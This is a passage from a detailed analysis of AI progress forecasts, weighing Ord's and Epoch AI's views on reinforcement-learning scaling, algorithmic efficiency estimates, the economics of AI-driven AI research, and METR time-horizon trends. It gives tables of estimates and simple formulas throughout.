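If RL returns are this poor, companies needed a reason to keep scaling it. Ord's answer is that the early increases barely changed the training bill. Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute then multiplies total training compute by

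(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase | Effect of 10x more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.09x |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.8x |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5x |
| 10 times pretraining | 9.2x |

The top row is Ord's illustration of the move from o1 to o3, for which OpenAI has not published real figures. In this illustration, about 9% more training compute improves performance as much as tripling the tokens in every answer. A company with many users would much rather pay for the extra training than for the extra tokens.

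By his rule, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute brings the same gain, but starting from parity with pretraining, it multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Starting from the 20% of pretraining compute that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1, it would multiply the total by 2.5.

In an October 2025 essay, Ord estimated that the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from parity, and he expected room for perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. A month later, in a preprint version titled *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a further 10x or 100x. He also softened his conclusion that AI companies "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, writing instead that they "may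 be losing" it.

### Why returns to RL might fall

Ord first linked the poor scaling to how little information an RL episode gives a model compared with pretraining. In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he checked the estimate of three bits per pretraining token against the size of GPT-4. He assumed GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters, which can store about 30 trillion bits, and had trained on about ten trillion tokens, so it could store about three bits per token.

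Ord estimated that when a task takes a model a million tokens, reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Partial credit could help, because a score with many possible values carries more information than a pass or a fail, but Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

But a fixed handicap can't explain a shallower slope, because it only shifts the curve on a logarithmic chart. Ord accepted this when a reader pointed it out. For the slope to fall, the model has to learn less from each token of RL as training continues.

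Longer episodes would have that effect. DeepSeek's paper on R1 includes a chart in which the model's responses lengthen steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, the compute for the whole run is proportional to

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n ≈ n² / 2

A developer then needs 100 times the compute to run ten times as many steps. If each tenfold increase in steps adds a fixed number of points to performance, each tenfold increase in compute adds only half as many.

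Ord was unsure of this calculation, which rests on one model's chart and an assumed link between steps and performance. It also explains only part of his estimate. The calculation makes RL half as steep as pretraining, so a GPT-sized step would take 10,000x more RL compute, but his chain of estimates reaches 1,000,000x, which requires RL to be a third as steep. He noted that longer episodes could account for the whole gap only if inference compute were worth as much as pretraining compute, which contradicts the 1,000x estimate in the chain.

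The reader who raised the objection guessed that a GPT-sized step would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much RL compute, and attributed some of the shortfall to overfitting on a limited set of training problems. As compute becomes the larger expense, the reader argued, developers will find it worthwhile to spend more on new problems, which should move the RL slope back towards that of pretraining. Developers could also limit the length of episodes.

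RL has worked despite giving models so little information, and Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in great depth. He expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs, and smaller gains outside the areas where companies train. METR's task suite is mostly software work, one of the areas where companies do train, so time horizons on it could keep rising while progress elsewhere lagged.

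### Where the gains from reasoning come from

The argument about cost depends on how much of a reasoning model's advantage disappears when it can't write a longer chain of thought. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about as much as a 10x increase in training compute, with a plausible range of 1x to 100x. Ord reanalysed Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comparing the model with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be the model Anthropic started from.

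He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token budgets and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. That gap is the gain from RL at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the improvement appears only when the reasoning model uses more tokens, up to about 30 times as many.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
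|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If Anthropic had improved its base model before adding RL, the gains at equal tokens would include that improvement and RL's own share would be even smaller. The percentages describe how much of the improvement a user gets only by paying for more tokens. They don't mean that 82% of the MATH gain would have happened without RL, because RL taught the model to use long chains well.

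The comparison also covers only one company's first reasoning model. Further RL can reduce the tokens a task needs, as when o3 matched o1's scores with a third as many tokens. Costs rise when people let the newer model reason at full length on tasks the older one could not do. In later work on hourly costs, Ord examines whether that has made long tasks more expensive relative to human labour.

### Epoch AI's reply

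In February 2026 Epoch AI called Ord's analysis useful but advised caution about the 10,000x figure. It said that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, that Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders cannot see.

Ord had already answered part of this in his preprint, which reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative compute labelled by OpenAI. The labels confirm that each axis covers 100x, but they don't give the absolute amount of RL compute or add any data points.

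Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the o1 and o3 slopes may already be out of date. RL was a small part of the cost of training those models, so OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently. Developers have since built better and more varied RL environments, which Epoch AI thinks has probably made the RL slope steeper. It cites a published experiment, at much smaller scale, in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another.

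If the slope doubled, Ord's main estimate would no longer hold. Scaling RL would then raise AIME scores as fast as scaling inference does, and going from 20% to 80% would take 100x more RL compute instead of 10,000x. A GPT-sized step would take 1,000x more instead of 1,000,000x. But neither side has a training curve from a frontier model newer than o3, so how much the slope has improved is a guess. Companies have also put much of their recent effort into new subjects, which might widen what models can do without improving the return from RL compute on a mathematics test.

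The budget calculation doesn't depend on the disputed slopes. A steeper slope would increase the gains from spending on RL beyond parity, but the company would still have to fund that spending.

Epoch AI also agrees that RL's gains come largely from letting models produce longer outputs, and that using more inference compute, where that is enough to solve a task, is often cheaper than more RL training. It disputes how long the extra cost lasts, since the price of a given capability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. Falling prices help people who can wait for a cheaper model, but new models set record time horizons at their launch prices.

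Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference compute applies to problems that a model can already solve some of the time, where more thinking raises the score. According to Epoch AI, RL has also made models able to do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have let them do before, including many in METR's suite. The exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks, so an estimate drawn from AIME could understate what RL compute does for time horizons, even if Ord has read the charts correctly.

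## The view that fast growth can continue

Task horizons could keep doubling quickly after growth in RL compute slows if other sources of growth compensate. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months, close to METR's estimate for models released since 2023. People who expect that pace to last point to better algorithms, reinforcement learning in new subjects, and AI systems that help build their successors. Some also expect each doubling to be easier than the one before.

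### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency, the multiplier A in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, rises as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Nearly all show several-fold gains each year, with very wide error bars.

In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate excludes everything developers do after pretraining. In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues measured capability with a broad index of benchmark scores and estimated about 6x a year, though two other methods in the same study gave 10x and 20x. Ho's own guess for all training, including RL, is 10x a year, but he says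 his guess might change from day to day.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly others can reproduce a capability once someone has reached it. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. For each of a dozen or so levels on a benchmark index, the analysis found the models that had set a new record for the least training compute and fitted a line through them. The training compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x on a weighted average. Single levels range from 2x to 30,000x, and some lines run through only two or three models. A critic in the discussion of the analysis suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute had inflated the result. Removing both left the median unchanged and lowered the average to 44x.

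| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Horizon growth that compute does not explain | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining, measured on a benchmark index | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with a level already reached | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |

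Catch-up is faster partly because companies that are behind can train on a stronger model's outputs. The company that first reaches a new time horizon has no stronger model to copy, so forecasts of the longest horizons should use the lower estimates.

If compute growth slows, it matters a lot whether algorithms improve 3x or 10x a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that horizons grow roughly as the 0.454 power of effective compute. If algorithms improve 3x a year, slowing compute growth from 4x to 2.5x a year lengthens the horizon's doubling time from 7.4 months to 9.1. If algorithms improve 10x a year, the doubling time lengthens only from 5.0 months to 5.7, and horizons would still double every eight months with no growth in training compute. These figures are only a rough guide because the exponent and the efficiency estimate come from different kinds of data. However, Ho notes that capabilities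 improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

### Why better algorithms may need more compute

The calculation above assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute slows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The study trained older and newer model designs at several scales and compared how much compute each needed for the same result. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with compute. It was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of recent large runs on the study's trend line, the gap exceeds 20,000 times.

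Most of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs grow. Much of the measured progress might therefore come from scaling up a few old ideas, in which case it would fade if scaling slowed. However, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments leave out gains made after pretraining. Separately, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improve only about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

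Better data may explain much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in model design alone produced that gain. He thinks most of it came from cleaner, more targeted and often synthetic text. He's less sure that progress from better data needs ever more training compute, and suggests that better RL environments might be enough to keep it going.

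### Reinforcement learning in new subjects

Epoch AI notes that developers have put much of their RL effort since o3 into subjects beyond mathematics and coding. Models may still make early gains with little compute in subjects that have had little RL, as they did in mathematics in 2024. Capabilities could therefore grow for a while even if total RL compute rises slowly, because developers would be spreading it over more kinds of task.

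The supply of suitable tasks and the difficulty of grading them limit this growth. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes how an AI system can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out, and use them to train its successor. This works well for code and mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Where checking is not easier, developers need human experts or real-world results, which arrive slowly.

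RL on new subjects also does little to raise METR's measure, which consists mostly of software work, unless the skills carry over. Training on legal work might make a model far more useful to lawyers without lengthening its measured time horizon. It would lengthen the horizon if it taught general habits such as planning and checking one's work, but Ord expects narrow gains.

### AI systems that do AI research

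If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, the resulting models can speed it up further. Anthropic and OpenAI published many figures on this in 2026, all self-reported. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was under 5% before the preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

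Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI systems write long programs easily and a company may merge code it once wouldn't have bothered to write. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more informative. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that researchers use the tools heavily, and presumably find them worth the money, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

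Epoch AI and METR have both looked for signs of the effect on output. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4x to 2x, well below the roughly 4x that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview.

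### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would sustain itself. By that they mean that progress would speed up even if companies added no researchers and no compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

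The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both to grow about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. They put the third number at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

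Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold productivity gain spread evenly over those 16 points is 9% a point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", although the loops appear to be strengthening.

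Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, argues that AI research has diminishing returns at every step, so each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger. His estimate comes from his own model, but most of the difference between it and the 9% figure could come from the productivity estimate. With the 1.4x to 2x from METR's survey, the same 16 points give only 2% to 4% each, and the loop would need to be about four to seven times stronger.

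The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point, so the 9% estimate would be enough. But research inputs are probably growing faster than that now, which raises the threshold. And if the return depends on growing compute, it would fall if compute growth slowed.

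Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can help horizons grow. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency would eventually lead to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. At the 4% implied by a twofold productivity gain, the total is about 1.4%. This is probably the best argument for the third ground, because AI research needs only to offset slower compute growth, which is much easier than causing an intelligence explosion.

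### Limits on AI research by AI

Even a strong feedback loop may stop driving growth. If half the cost of training a model comes from a process AI systems can improve and half from one they cannot, making the first process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends once the part AI cannot improve makes up most of the cost. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, such as in making inference more efficient, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

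*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers think the robot reaches only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to a 2026 article in The Decoder on the costs of AI agents, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, most of it on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

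Running more agents doesn't easily get around this. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) reviews experiments with parallel agents and finds that they finish many separate problems faster but gain little on harder ones. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view from spending data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises their finding that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more research money than the last.

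METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the economics paper's contributors, is less reassuring. It lists shortages of data, of compute for training and experiments, and of skills outside research as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. But it does not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, found no sustained twofold speedup. But in early November, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. That agrees with METR's estimate, though METR relied on Anthropic's internal capability index, which outsiders cannot check against the public one. If METR is right, AI research is already adding to the growth of capabilities at one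 leading company, and the fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues doubted looks less far-fetched.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

The last reason is that each doubling of the task horizon may take less progress than the one before. To go from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, a model has to learn to read unfamiliar code, run tests and recover from its own mistakes. But a model that can already do a week's work may need few new skills to do two weeks' work. If so, horizons grow faster than exponentially.

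Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The time for n doublings is

D × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes four months (D = 4) and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (q = 0.9), ten doublings take about 26 months, compared with 40 at a constant four months each. That would turn a 16-hour horizon into one of about eight working years. The formula also implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months, so it must fail at some point, either because horizons that long stop being meaningful or because progress reaches a limit the formula leaves out.

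The same effect could offset a slowdown in compute. If effective compute grew half as fast, each doubling of the task horizon would take twice as long. But if each doubling needed 10% less progress than the last, the doubling time would return to its old value after about seven doublings.

Some evidence suggests that long tasks are easier for AI agents than their length implies. Ord had modelled an agent as failing at a constant rate, so that its chance of success halves with each additional stretch of work as long as its time horizon. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that a failure rate that declines during the task may fit equally well, according to *On economics of ASI agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent would succeed about 0.1% of the time with a constant failure rate and about 2% of the time with a declining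 rate in the middle of Hamilton's range.

A failure rate that declines over the course of a task does not by itself make horizons grow faster than exponentially. When a new model halves the failure rate throughout a task, its horizon doubles if the rate is constant and grows about 2.5x if the rate declines in that way. But every halving multiplies the horizon by the same 2.5x, so growth stays exponential if halvings come at a steady pace. For growth to be faster than exponential, the decline would have to become steeper from one generation of models to the next, or models would have to halve their failure rates at shorter and shorter intervals.

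The clearest test would be to plot horizon against effective compute on logarithmic axes. If doublings get easier, the line should bend upwards. For the Llama and Qwen models that Whitfill and colleagues tested, it bent slightly downwards, though none was a reasoning model and their horizons were short. The faster doubling since 2024 doesn't settle whether doublings are getting easier either, because RL compute was also rising steeply. METR's suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, where the effect ought to be largest.

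Long tasks may also need skills that short ones don't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents could become very good at benchmark-like research and still lack taste or the ability to learn efficiently in a new environment. A person who spends months on a project learns a great deal from it. For a model that can't do this, going from week-long to month-long tasks might be harder than going from day-long to week-long ones.

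### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the last two grounds in one model. The model treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute, and one parameter sets how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs than the one before. In the model, AI systems take over more of the coding in AI research as horizons lengthen. This speeds up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute and lengthens horizons again. Horizon growth can therefore speed up even if training compute grows at a steady or slowing rate.

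Most of that speedup is still to come. When the project released the model, one of its forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up software research by only about 1.1x. The same forecaster used a current doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, because part of the acceleration might have been temporary. The forecaster also moved the final dates later to account for shortages of training data.

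The project updated its forecasts in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks the project was right to move its dates earlier. But he puts the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the project's estimate. He also questions why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The update responded to evidence from a single company, and Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates a long way.

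## Whether reinforcement learning caused the faster doubling of 2024 and 2025

The speedup in horizon growth could have several causes. If RL caused it, growth should slow once developers can no longer raise RL compute so quickly. If models improved mainly by reasoning for longer, growth depends on how much users will pay for each task. Developers also trained their models heavily on coding, which makes up much of METR's suite, so part of the speedup may not extend to other work.

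### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures of capability for a speedup:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- METR's 50% time horizon on the 228-task suite, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematics tests, from competition problems to much harder ones
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve classification problems

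Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One is a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another is a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so that both the level and the slope can change when reasoning models arrive. A third is a line that may bend once. The other five accelerate smoothly, ranging from a curve that steepens very gradually to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

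A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI scored each curve on models released after those used to fit it. For METR's horizon, it first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the horizons of later ones. It then added one model at a time to the fitting data, making new predictions each time, until the data ran out. The main score was the root mean square error on models released within the next six months.

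On ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their trend was about two to three times as steep. For METR's horizon, that means a doubling time a half to a third as long. The conclusions held when Epoch AI changed which models it included, for example by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

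The size of the speedup is much less certain than its existence. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that METR's horizon had grown only 40% faster from October 2024 than before.

The two-line curve also had some help from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew when reasoning models had appeared and that scores had risen faster since. None of the eight curves can speed up and then slow down again, so the test could detect an acceleration but not whether it was already fading.

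Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused recent RL training on that setting. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could be hard to detect.

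### Whether the task suite exaggerates the speedup

The acceleration in METR's data could come from the way METR measures horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

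Leading models crossed this easy stretch just as the trend steepened. On the larger suite, METR estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Steady progress in ability could therefore appear as a burst of growth in horizons.

But this probably explains little of the speedup in METR's published figures. METR's curve leaves out the flat stretch, so its horizons don't jump when a model crosses it. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability on a scale that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so growth in ability sped up too. The flat stretch would matter more if METR adopted a curve that follows it.

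### Several changes in the same few months

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Within a few months, developers were using much more RL after pretraining, models were writing long chains of thought, and inference compute per task was rising. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models captures all of these changes together. Any comparison of models by release date also combines them.

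Two estimates also put the start of the speedup a few months before the o1 preview of September 2024. Epoch AI placed the speedup in ECI in April 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong, finds a kink in the horizon trend at around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024. With so few leading models, the estimated break could easily be a few months off, so this is only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models started the speedup.

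Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to separate reasoning from everything else. They modelled the horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are both S-shaped functions of the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both curves are fitted to 15 leading models, the base curve levels off from November 2024, and the reasoning curve should level off from June 2026. On this account, reasoning training kept horizons growing quickly after the gains from larger base models had faded.

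The reasoning term covers any change that arrived with reasoning models, so it doesn't isolate RL. The data also don't clearly require a separate reasoning term. A single S-curve without one had a much smaller error on the same models, though partly because Ge and colleagues fitted that curve by minimising this error.

They acknowledge that they could check their curves only against the data used to fit them, and they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible. The single S-curve has already failed as a forecast. Its midpoint falls in June 2025, when leading models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's original suite. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, reached 289 minutes on the same suite that November.

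### What the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth

Epoch AI measured the gain from reasoning in units of pretraining compute. It fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, whose compute it could estimate. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, although the reasoning training itself had probably increased total compute by less than 20%.

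Estimates for two mathematics tests and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also around 10x, but they ranged from 1x to 100x. Epoch AI describes several parts of its method as "quite suspicious". The curve relies on few models, some of which may have seen the test questions in training, and outsiders can't be sure which base model o1 came from. The estimate also combines the effect of RL with that of o1's longer answers.

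### What each cause would predict

The likely causes have different consequences, which the table sets out. The predictions about the gap between horizons are the least certain.

| Cause | RL-trained model held to short outputs | Tasks that are hard to check automatically | Gap between 50% and 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL improved the model itself | Keeps most of its lead | Little speedup | Wider if RL taught some long tasks and not others |
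| Longer chains of thought and more inference compute | Loses most of its lead | Speedup wherever longer thinking helps | Unchanged or narrower, since rechecking also prevents slips on easy tasks |
| Developers concentrated on coding | Keeps its lead on coding | Little speedup outside coding | Wider if the gains came on a few kinds of long task |

RL is also one of the main ways developers focus on coding, so the first and third rows overlap. Better coding data in pretraining would belong only in the third row.

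### Short outputs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a partial test because users can turn off its extended thinking. Epoch AI compared its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, expressing each gain as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. On a logarithmic scale, the gain without extended thinking was about half the full gain. If the full gain was equivalent to a 10x increase in pretraining compute, reasoning training and extended thinking each contributed a factor of about three.

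Epoch AI credits half of the improvement to training, but some of that half comes from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Ord compared the two models at equal token counts and credited most of the improvement to longer chains of thought. Both estimates also attribute to RL anything else that Anthropic improved between the two models.

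In these results, RL did not produce the whole gain when answers were kept short, but longer answers don't seem to account for all of it either. But both comparisons use exam questions. In METR's tasks, a model spends many of its tokens running code and reading the results, so limiting its private reasoning might matter less there, or it might matter more if long tasks depend on planning.

### Tasks that are hard to check

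RL should help most where a program can grade the result, and some results fit this. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did hardly any better than other models on a creative-writing benchmark or on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can work out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly saw minimal gains in personal writing and text editing from the o1 preview.

But on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which has a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain from reasoning. That figure probably overstates how widely the gains spread, since benchmarks mostly contain closed questions with checkable answers, the kind on which reasoning models do best.

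The lack of gains on writing doesn't clearly favour RL over longer chains of thought, because thinking for longer may help less with a short story than with a proof. WeirdML V2 is more informative because progress there has not sped up, even though a program can score its tasks easily. Nothing in the setup Epoch AI describes stops a model from reasoning at length before it submits code, so if longer chains alone had caused the acceleration, it should have appeared in WeirdML V2 too. This suggests that practice on particular kinds of task mattered, though a single benchmark with one year of earlier data is weak evidence.

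METR's suite consists of tasks well suited to RL. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. This shows that horizons on realistic work are shorter, but not that they have grown more slowly.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

A cause that made models better at every task by the same proportion would shift the whole success curve to the right, and both horizons would grow together. Gains concentrated on some long tasks would flatten the curve and widen the gap between the two horizons.

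In early 2026, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* called the recent divergence of the two horizons "a big trend break" because the two had previously moved closely together. Others replied that measurement noise had probably inflated the latest 50% estimates, and that some METR staff thought so too.

The gap widens in METR's figures. The 50% horizons in the table come from METR and its later check on its modelling. The first two 80% horizons come from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and its comments, where a METR researcher gives 42 minutes for what he thinks is Claude Opus 4.5. The last 80% horizon follows from METR's check.

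| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | about 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 |

From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months and the 80% horizon about every five months. These rates are rough because the first row uses METR's original suite. The first two rows also predate METR's March 2026 correction, but that correction generally raises 80% horizons, so applying it would probably make the earlier gaps smaller and the widening larger.

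Much of the divergence still seems to come from the curve that METR fits. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's result as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from ten to about four.

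METR also fitted a version in which every model has the same slope, so the ratio between the two horizons is the same for all of them. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other that METR tried, including its standard one. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope won on 11 of their 12 scoring measures. With a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has horizons of roughly eight hours and 95 minutes, a ratio of about five, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models.

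The 80% horizons are very uncertain. For the model that METR put at 42 minutes, the LessWrong reanalysis calculated about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and about five minutes on randomly chosen tasks. A statistician who works with METR estimated 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. It is also unclear whether the slope has changed over time. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, notes that the trend in slopes across companies became statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5.

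Part of the divergence does look like uneven progress. Without METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls 40%, to about seven hours. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few long machine-learning tasks that involve optimising something. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Claude Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation, which could reflect RL on similar problems or a more general emphasis on AI research, and the gap between horizons doesn't show which.

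### How much of the speedup belongs to RL

On the larger suite, the horizon grew from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 119 minutes for o3, released 11 months later. That is about four and a half doublings. The old trend of one doubling every seven months would have produced a little over one and a half, about three fewer.

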